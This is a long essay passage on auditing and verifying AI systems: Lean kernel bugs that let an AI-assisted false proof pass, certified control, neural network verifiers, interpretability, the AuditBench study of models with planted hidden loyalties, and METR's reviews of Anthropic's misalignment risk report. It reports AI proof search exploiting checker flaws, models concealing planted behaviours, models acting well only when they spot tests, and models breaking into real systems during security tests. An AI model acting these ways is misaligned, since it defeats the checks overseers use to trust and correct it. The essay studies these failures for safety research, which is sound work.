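Lean's kernel had a serious deficiency. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, is false. The official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel didn't check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but failed to check a name elsewhere, and the proof contained an expression that got past both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

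Two programs written by different people will rarely make the same mistake by chance, but an AI system that searches for an acceptable proof may find a combination of mistakes that would almost never occur by chance.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, draws a lesson close to Hoare's. Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, the proof assistant used for the seL4 proof, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. Its rules cover complicated kinds of definition that other systems build outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so that a mistake in building them can't lead to a contradiction. This is tedious, but it leaves less to trust. He also doubts the value of a second checker, because he knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted.

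Two days later, de Moura reported some counterevidence. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught every one. These results show that the second checker adds protection, but they don't quite answer Paulson, because they came from deliberate probes and not from proofs that anybody had believed. They also don't affect his main point about the kernel's size. De Moura has since written that the Lean team is also working on simpler kernels.

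The team also responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. Con-leche comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) notes that a compiler bug could still introduce errors into the running program. The team therefore translated con-leche into a second language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to cause the same error in both checkers. The Riemann proof passed both.

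It also avoided settling any step by running compiled code, a shortcut that Lean allows but that makes a proof depend on the compiler being correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows the danger. For one function that cuts a piece out of a text, Lean's logic gave an empty result and the compiled code gave the whole text. Together, these results prove that an empty text is not empty, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this "proof" includes trust in the compiler. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms behind the Riemann proof.

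### What people still had to read

No checker can verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly, but the statement would compile without an error.

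For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to read Mathlib's statement, which amounts to this:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

They also had to read the definition of ζ and the definitions it depends on, since the theorem would be worthless if ζ named a different function. Most of that work was done before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory of these functions and the formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. Mathlib also contains proofs of familiar facts, such as ζ(2) = π²/6, which a wrong definition would be unlikely to satisfy. Readers therefore had to understand a short statement and some well-tested definitions, and could leave the 17 million lines to the checkers.

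Many results are much harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He thought by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it. This is evidence because a mistake in a definition would often make the theorem false, but it is an odd assurance to rely on.

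A certificate can also be valid for a different claim from the one people remember. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 of these in which the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof did not follow the written proof it accompanied. The Lean theorem is still proved, but it doesn't support the written argument. Torres points out that Alpöge's proof can't have this problem because it has no written version.

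Madhavapeddy (2026) noted in *Was software just always too complex for humans?* that nobody understood the Riemann proof when the community certified it. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers, with help from three AI models. Its second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter than the original. Six kernels accepted it. The rewrite added little to the evidence that the hypothesis is true, but it gave mathematicians a much better chance of understanding why it is true.

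### Software that nobody reads

AI systems now write programs faster than people can read them. Suppose an AI writes the code that applies discounts in an online shop. A programmer reading the code may overlook what happens when a customer combines two vouchers, and a tester may try 10,000 baskets without trying one that contains three. The AI could instead supply a proof that no basket has a total below zero, which would cover all the cases that the programmer and the tester missed. But a program that makes everything free would also meet this specification, so the shop would need a better one.

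In *Releasing AI-generated software*, the programmer Seemann (2026) starts from a remark by Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on readable code. Martin had announced in July that he no longer read any of the code from his AI agents and relied instead on a long series of tests and quality measures. Seemann's first reaction was to ask how anyone could then know the code was correct, but he quickly decided this was unfair, since reading code had never been foolproof either. He argues that engineering consists of making falsifiable predictions about a program, which people can do without seeing the code. He accepts that the usual failure is the test nobody thought to write. He also argues that AI-written software only has to be better than what people produce, though he doesn't claim it already is. He points out that a person still signs off on each release, and that a language model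 can't be sent to prison.

Nir Shavit, a professor at MIT, goes further in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026). He expects AI systems to abandon tidy, readable code as they train for performance, much as programs for chess and Go stopped playing like people. In his view, people will study a program mainly by watching what it does, and will rely on AI tools to establish that it is correct. He sees no loss in this, because the AI that wrote a program can always analyse or change it later.

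Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, is less relaxed. He thinks better models alone will produce "mountains of slop code". He wants people to write formal specifications for every service and have AI derive the software from them, with a machine-checked proof. In April 2026 he found it hard to believe that anyone would ever specify all the layers of hardware and software in use, but by November he found it entirely plausible. Because specifications inevitably leave things out, he also wants many different implementations of each one, preferably from different AI models, so that one mistake doesn't bring everything down at once.

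The three disagree more about what should replace reading code than about reading code itself. The seL4 programmers' experience supports Seemann, since they missed many faults in code they had deliberately kept plain. But his remedy has the weakness of all testing, which gets worse if one model writes both the program and the tests, because the same misunderstanding can then cause errors in both. If Shavit's tools give only verdicts, people are trusting one opaque component instead of another. If the tools produce proofs, a small checker can confirm them, and his proposal becomes much the same as Madhavapeddy's.

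Con-leche is a good test of whether AI can produce software of this kind, because Claude wrote both the program and the proof. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, had 247 test proofs with a known right answer. Con-leche rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and declined to judge the other 3. It accepted 144 of the 150 valid ones and declined the other 6, so it gave no wrong answers. It also checked all of Mathlib with about half as many machine instructions as the official kernel. The official kernel got all 247 right, so the tests alone give no reason to prefer con-leche. The reason to prefer it is its proof, which also covers bugs that nobody has yet thought to test for.

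The conditions were favourable, however. Mario Carneiro had already developed a mathematical model of Lean's logic, so con-leche had a precise standard to meet, and Joachim Breitner of the Lean team supervised the work heavily. An online shop has no comparable model, so somebody would have to write one.

### Certified control

Unlike a program's behaviour, which follows from its text, the truth of a claim about the physical world depends on facts that no text contains. In 2021, Daniel Jackson of MIT and his colleagues proposed certified control, a partial solution to this problem for cars. The car's main controller, which can be as complicated as its designers like, must submit a certificate with each action it proposes. The certificate contains sensor readings that show the action is safe. A small monitor, which does no perception of its own, checks the certificate, and a simple fallback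 takes over if the check fails.

Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflections of laser light, lends itself to this. If a beam comes back from 60 metres away, nothing solid was blocking that line for 60 metres. Suppose that a car needs 50 metres to stop and its lane is 3.5 metres wide. The controller could submit 15 beams, all reflected from beyond 50 metres, that cross the lane at that distance no more than 25 centimetres apart. The monitor compares each distance with 50 metres and each gap with 25 centimetres. (The road nearer the car needs further beams at wider angles, which the monitor can check in the same way.)

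The learned main controller is still useful in falling snow, where many beams bounce off snowflakes and a crude guard would brake for them. The controller can identify the reflections from snow and build its certificate from the beams that passed between the flakes. The monitor can check the certificate regardless of how the controller chose those beams.

Suppose the learned perception fails to detect a child in the road. Checking the path against a list of detected objects would miss the error. But the child's body blocks several neighbouring beams, so no set of long reflections covers the lane, and the controller cannot produce a valid certificate, however high its confidence. The car now needs evidence that the road is clear, rather than just a lack of evidence that it is blocked.

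The guarantee still depends on the laser, the brakes and the readings. The laser could miss a thin post in a 25-centimetre gap or a surface that reflects its light poorly. The monitor also needs evidence that the controller hasn't altered the readings, such as a digital signature from the sensor. The certificate shows that no child is in the lane now, but the readings can't prove that the child on the pavement will stay there.

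Jackson's team also designed a certificate for lane markings, in which the controller submits the lines it has found and the monitor checks that they have a plausible shape and match edges in the camera image. This is weaker evidence, since a long crack or a shadow can have edges too. The method works best when a simple physical measurement can settle the claim, but many of the judgements for which engineers use learned perception can't be settled that way.

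### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want certificates for the effects of AI systems in general. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). One of the co-authors is Stuart Russell, who had argued for building AI from parts with precise meanings. The programme calls for three things:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world
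- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't

The weakness is the condition "if the world model is right", because nobody can prove that a description of the world is true. The braking guard's proof, for example, assumed a deceleration of 5 m/s², which is false on a wet road. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that no available model of, say, human biology is accurate enough to support strong guarantees about what an AI system might do to people.

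Defenders of the programme reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, and the proof then has to cover them all. If engineers assume only that the car can slow by at least 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s is

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 3) ≈ 77 metres,

and a guard that brakes at that distance is safe on the wet road too. The running system can also compare the model with what actually happens. If the car brakes gently one day and slows less than the model allows, it has learned that the model is wrong and can switch to something more cautious before the error matters.

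This is a good answer for brakes, where engineers can measure the worst case and only a few things matter. It is much less convincing for an AI system that advises people or designs molecules. Nobody knows the worst case for these systems, and a range wide enough to be safe could include disasters after almost any action, so the verifier would approve nothing. Observation also helps only with errors that become visible gradually. The guarantee is therefore most useful where the relevant part of the world is small and well measured, as it roughly was in certified control.

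Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on these ideas in 2024, under Dalrymple's direction. By late 2026, the programme's three parts had advanced very unevenly. AI could write proofs with millions of lines, and small programs could check them, so the verifier looked far more practical than it had two years earlier. De Moura still expected trouble with scale, because mathematicians were proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, which the independent checkers could not yet handle. Specifications were harder, because people had trouble keeping up with the definitions even in pure mathematics, where everyone agrees on what the words mean. The world model benefited least, because better proofs cannot show whether its assumptions are true.

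## What an audit can establish about an opaque network

A network that nobody understands is still a complete and exact formula. An auditor who has the weights can run it on any input, change one number and run it again, or question a thousand copies at once. Nobody can audit a bank or a new drug that thoroughly. The auditor can also examine the same model that people will use, and its developers don't have to accept a less accurate one or pay for sparse training. These are good reasons to leave a complicated model as it is and work on checking it.

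### Proving what a network can output

To verify a network f, an auditor needs a region X of permitted inputs and a safe set S of outputs, and has to show that

f(x) is in S for every x in X.

For example, X might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness level in each pixel. S would contain every output in which "stop sign" has the highest score. One input in X with an output outside S is a counterexample and shows the property is false.

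Most of the networks that people verify are built from a simple function called ReLU. ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two such units and one input:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

Suppose the specification requires the output to stay between 0 and 1. The quickest check computes the range of each part separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 and 2 − 0, or in [−1, 2]. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because the method ignores the fact that both units read the same x. To get −1, the first unit would have to output 0, which needs x = 0, while the second outputs 1, which needs x = 2.

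Splitting the problem into cases fixes this:

- If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is at least 1, both units are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range is [0, 1], and the network meets its specification.

Each unit can be on or off, so each extra unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice many of these can't occur. The example has two units but needs two cases rather than four, because x is never negative, so the first unit is never off.

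Better bounds can remove more cases. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2 and never below the line az, for any a from 0 to 1. If z = x − 1, the upper line is x/2, so f(x) is at least x − x/2, which is never negative on this range. The lower line shows that f(x) is at most x − a(x − 1), which is no more than 2 − a. This upper limit is 2 when a = 0 and 1 when a = 1. A program that chooses a good value for a can therefore prove the property without splitting into cases.

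Lines this tight are rarely available throughout a larger network. The best current verifiers adjust the lines to get the tightest limits they can, split the problem into cases on a few units, and drop every case in which the limits already prove the property. CORELS avoids trying every rule list in much the same way.

### From 300 neurons to 138 million weights

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made the method famous with their program Reluplex. They tested it on 45 networks that advise an aircraft whether to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each piece of advice. One property limited how the network could score "no turn needed" when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. To put off splitting for as long as possible, Reluplex let units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repaired them one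 at a time, and split only on those that kept needing repairs. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method can be fast on every network.

The original checks on the aircraft networks took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 three of the thirteen competing programs settled all 186 checks, with a limit of under two minutes for each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the programs can find faults as well as rule them out.

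The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties the organisers set for VGGNet16. Some allowed a change to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 numbers in the picture. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems.

Attention adds a difficulty besides size, because it involves exponentials and products, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is. α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 problems about two vision transformers, which process pictures with the same kind of attention that language models use. Each transformer had fewer than 80,000 weights. Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept bottleneck, has about 100,000 times as many.

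Another program, ACT, reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers were true. But the test's designers had removed the pictures for which they could find counterexamples, and warned that the test might therefore not expose a faulty verifier. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

The properties themselves are modest. Most of those about pictures say that small changes will not alter the network's answer, which is not the same as saying that the answer is right. The two vision transformers were right about only 60% and 62% of ordinary test pictures. Developers can train networks so that such proofs are easier to find, but they pay for it in accuracy:

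| Largest change per pixel, as a share of full brightness | Pictures classified correctly | Pictures classified correctly, with a proof that no such change alters the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The networks in both rows have the same design and were trained to recognise ten kinds of object. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of full brightness, so even the second network has no guarantee against rain or a sticker.

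Text is harder still, because it is unclear which inputs belong in the region. One set of problems in the competition concerned classifiers that recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The designers used a language model to turn each sentence and its rewordings into lists of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those lists and asked whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in it. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to 662. But a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and a reworded question that nobody thought of may lie outside it. Although the proofs are correct, it is therefore hard to tell how far they apply to a conversation. They also cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the language model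 that produced its inputs.

### Faults in the verifiers

Neural network verifiers are complicated programs that people have to trust. In one competition, eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. The winner had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. A new program called Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

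A verifier that reports a property false must supply a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it, but a verifier that reports a property true supplies no proof. Researchers have begun to produce proofs that a separate checker can confirm, and Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require them. Until then, an auditor who reports that a network is verified is also relying on the verifier's code being correct.

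Rounding causes another gap. Verifiers mostly work with exact numbers, but computers round the result of each step, and different computers may round differently. An input close to the edge of the safe set can therefore be a counterexample on one machine and not on another. The organisers had to write a special rule for inputs whose outputs were within 0.0001 of making them counterexamples. Hoare had the same worry in 1969 about proofs that treat a computer's numbers as ordinary whole numbers.

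One test in the competition had planted faults. The developers of α,β-CROWN built networks with counterexamples that are hard to find by the usual search, which starts from an input and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction brings the output closer to failure. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple relies on that search to find counterexamples. It found 1,007 in the rest of the main track and none of the planted ones. α,β-CROWN found 45, and Vibecheck found 39. (Vibecheck was the runner-up overall. Its developers had written it with Claude in two months, and none of its answers in the main track was marked incorrect.)

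This is good evidence for verification, because an auditor who had run only the usual search would have reported these networks as sound. α,β-CROWN's lead is less informative, because its developers set the problems. The faults could be found partly because each property was an exact statement about numbers, and nobody has such a statement for "this model will not deceive its users".

### Compact proofs

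A verifier usually treats a network as an arbitrary formula, without using any understanding of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network would make proofs about it shorter. They trained small transformers with one attention layer to pick the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

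Suppose the list has four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. An auditor could run the model on all of them, which would give its exact accuracy and would require no understanding at all. But these models mostly work in a simple way, by giving most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. An auditor who knows this can prove something with far fewer checks. A simplified version of the argument, with invented figures, goes like this:

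1. For each possible last number, and each pair of numbers in the list, check that the larger of the pair gets an attention score at least 3.3 higher. The largest of the four then receives at least 1/(1 + 3e^(−3.3)), or about 90%, of the attention.
2. Check that copying a number puts it at least 5 points ahead of every wrong answer, and that no other number in the list can reduce this lead by more than 20 points.
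3. The right answer is then ahead by at least 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points, so the model is right on every list.

Each step involves at most 64³, or 262,144, comparisons. The number of checks would be the same for a list of ten numbers, although the limits would be weaker. Testing every list of ten would take more than 10¹⁸ runs of the model.

A short proof can guarantee less accuracy than the model has, though. Suppose the attention scores for neighbouring numbers, such as 62 and 63, are too close for the first step. If a list contains both its largest number and the next number down, the auditor then has to count it as a possible mistake. There are 1,024,254 such lists, or 6.1% of the total, so the proof would guarantee only 93.9% accuracy even if the model never made a mistake.

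Gross and his colleagues tried 102 ways to construct proofs, on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. I don't expect proof quality to track understanding perfectly in general, but the result gives auditors a much-needed way to check how well they understand a model.

A proof that relies on a wrong explanation of a model gives a weak guarantee or none, so the strength of the guarantee tests whether the explanation is faithful. The pruned circuits in sparse models had no such test, and some looked convincing but misdescribed the models they came from.

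The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in the weights that an explanation such as "attend to the largest number and copy it" leaves out. In normal use these tend to cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards the same mistake. With several layers, these allowances compound until the guarantee is worthless. The method also needs an exact definition of a right answer, which most requests to a language model don't have.

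### Hopes for inspection

An auditor can inspect a model without a formal specification by looking inside it for signs of something worrying, such as a plan to mislead the user. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the goal to an MRI scan that would show a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that goal within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

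His optimism came from methods for reading ordinary dense networks. One of these, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the model's internal state h as a sum,

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + e.

Each d is a pattern of activity across many neurons, called a feature, and each a is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any time. The remainder, e, is what the features don't capture. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is evidence that the feature affects behaviour.

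Researchers can also trace how features lead to one another. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a feature for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". Amodei acknowledged that people had traced only a few circuits by hand, while he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

He also described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a fault to find.

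### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied a few days later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He now thinks it is a mistake to reject testing for failing a standard that inspecting a model's internal workings doesn't meet either. The inspection tools have errors of their own, such as the remainder e, and researchers seldom know the right answer to compare their findings with. Nanda says he used to believe that only inspection could be trusted, because a deceptive model could fake its answers but not its internal workings.

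An auditor's hardest problem is proving that something is absent from a network. An auditor who finds a circuit for deception has learned something definite, but one who finds none may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule it out. In Hoare's terms, the second auditor has found no obvious deficiencies in a complicated design.

A reader of the post suggested a way round this. If people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain deception. Another reader doubted that the "understood" part would be understood well enough for this, because a feature may not mean quite what its label suggests, and its exact strength can carry extra information. Concept bottlenecks leak information in the same way. A third reader estimated that current explanations account for no more than 20–50% of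 even the tiny parts of models that they try to explain, so the suggestion, though sound in principle, is far from usable.

Nanda still wants inspection as one layer among several, because it may catch things that tests miss. The benefit depends on how much the faults that inspection misses differ from those that tests miss, as it does when AI models check each other's work.

By December 2025 his own team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods it could test on practical tasks (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes". A probe is a small classifier that detects one thing from a model's internal state, such as whether the user is asking for something harmful. It is simple enough to check against examples, but it doesn't explain the rest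 of the model.

### Models with known hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on 56 language models. The researchers had planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each model, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, which the model did not disclose when asked directly. An AI agent did the auditing, and the researchers varied the tools it could use.

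The agent did best with tools that worked only with the model's inputs and outputs, especially those that used other models to generate varied questions. Tools for examining the model's internals could also help, but less. Some tools that worked well when the researchers tested them separately did not make the agent more successful, so a tool that produces useful evidence may not help an auditor draw the right conclusion. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples, and extra training against confessing made auditing harder.

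This supports Nanda's view that inspection has no general advantage over testing, at least with present tools and an AI agent as the auditor. The experiment doesn't give a detection rate for real faults, which arise by accident during ordinary training, and an auditor doesn't know in advance whether a network has one. Deliberate sabotage could be harder to detect than anything in the experiment, because cryptographic theory describes planted faults that no efficient audit could find under standard assumptions.

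### Testing for consistency

Testing is the easiest method to apply to a large model, and often the only one. But if 10,000 randomly chosen tests produce no failures, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a service that answers a million questions a day, that could still mean 300 failures a day. This bound holds only if the tests resemble the questions people will ask, and an attacker will choose questions unlike the tests.

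An audit's result also depends on how the tester counts successes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

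Chance alone would produce much of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get four answers in a row right about 88.5% of the time. The lower figure is still more useful to anyone who plans to rely on the model repeatedly, and an auditor who reported only single tries would mislead them. But the scores don't predict how often a model will fail at, say, bookkeeping, because the questions are not a random sample of what people ask. The researchers chose them partly because a failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing things in pictures.

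Auditors can also search records of what a model has already done. In 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, and a fourth incident was in that set.

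Anthropic found the missing set while preparing for an outside audit, as it gathered records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The first scan had failed because it did not cover all the relevant records, which is a more ordinary problem than an opaque network.

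### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intended. It supports this with several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic lists weaknesses in its own case, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing the test does not show how it behaves elsewhere.

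In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

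The two halves of this judgement are compatible. Silence from a smoke alarm that may not work is weak evidence that there is no fire, but a fire is still unlikely if nothing in the room can burn. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well.

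The review had other limits. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was an audit of an argument about the models, not of the models themselves. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during that process.

METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An assurance based on what models cannot yet do has to be renewed as they improve, and the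 October review gives little reason to expect that the same methods would reveal when the assurance no longer held.

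## Where the analogy fails for learned models

Hoare's advice assumes that developers could build a simpler system and that its faults would then be easier to see. Both assumptions are doubtful for learned models. People design the training, not the model it produces, and the task may be too complicated for any simple program. Many learned tasks also have no clear standard of correctness. Even where a simpler model exists, it may be worse, and people who read it may not notice that it is.

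### Tasks without a specification

A sorting program is correct if it returns the items it was given in ascending order. Nobody can write a similar test for whether a picture shows a pedestrian. A rule about upright figures with two legs would include a shop mannequin and leave out a child in a pram. A helpful answer is even harder to define, because the same advice may help one person and mislead another. Without a specification, nobody can check that a model has no deficiencies, however simple the model is.

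Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in her keynote paper *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) that ordinary software has much the same problem. She separates what people need in the world from the machine that is supposed to provide it. A proof can show that code matches its specification, but both belong to the machine. The proof doesn't show that the specification matches the need, and people may never have put much of that need into words.

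Shaw gives an example that Nancy Leveson published in 1986. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by adding small amounts of a catalyst. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve. The engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers took it to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting. So the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. A proof that the program left its own variables unchanged would still have been valid.

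Shaw thinks that AI makes this worse, because language models learn only from what people have recorded, which she calls "digital shadows" of reality. Her argument is more convincing for one client's unstated wishes than for common knowledge. Image classifiers recognise most pedestrians without a definition, and people turned to machine learning largely because it can learn things that nobody could write down as rules. But even when a model has learned the right idea of a pedestrian, there is no statement of that idea to check the model against.

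Shaw would replace correctness with a degree of confidence that software is fit for its purpose. Developers would record what they know about each property, how far they trust it and where it came from. The requirement might be a response within 10 milliseconds 90% of the time. A benchmark might give 8 ± 2 milliseconds, with high credibility, and observation in use 9 ± 5 milliseconds, with low credibility. This suits learned models, since a test score and a proof about a guard can go in the same record. It also falls short of Hoare's first method, because a reader has to weigh many uncertain entries and can't simply see that nothing is wrong.

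The best reply is that people can often specify the worst outcomes even when they can't specify good ones. Nobody can define good driving, but everyone agrees that a car should not hit a wall it had time to stop for, and the braking guard only has to enforce that rule. An agent's developers can forbid it to send passwords to strangers without defining a good email. Rules like these are short enough to meet Hoare's standard. But they don't cover harms that nobody thought to list, and some, such as "do not hit a pedestrian", still depend on the undefined word "pedestrian".

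A partial specification can also be wrong. The usual one for image classifiers requires the answer to stay the same when each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks to meet it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of full brightness. Their best network classified 74% of the attacked pictures correctly, a record at the time. They predicted that larger networks and more data would slowly raise this accuracy until it levelled off at about 90%.

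They then showed people the pictures that had fooled the network. From this small study they estimated that people would also score about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their labels. One had started as a horse but no longer looked like one. On such a picture, a network that meets the specification must give an answer most people would call wrong. The specification is exact, short and easy to read, and researchers had used it for years. The mistake in it became apparent when people looked at the pictures it applied to.

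### Training code and trained weights

The program that approves loans or drives a car is the trained model, and its faults are in the weights. The program that trains it can be a few hundred lines that repeatedly take an example, have the model make a prediction, measure the error and adjust the weights. A careful reader might well conclude that this training code obviously has no deficiencies, but that wouldn't show that the model has none.

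The same training method can produce very different models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes networks trained on artificial data in which one simple cue and several complicated ones each gave the right answer every time. The networks used only the simple cue. When the researchers removed the simple cue and trained again with the same method and number of examples, the networks used the complicated cues and were still 100% accurate. Someone who had read only the training code could not have told which cues a network would use.

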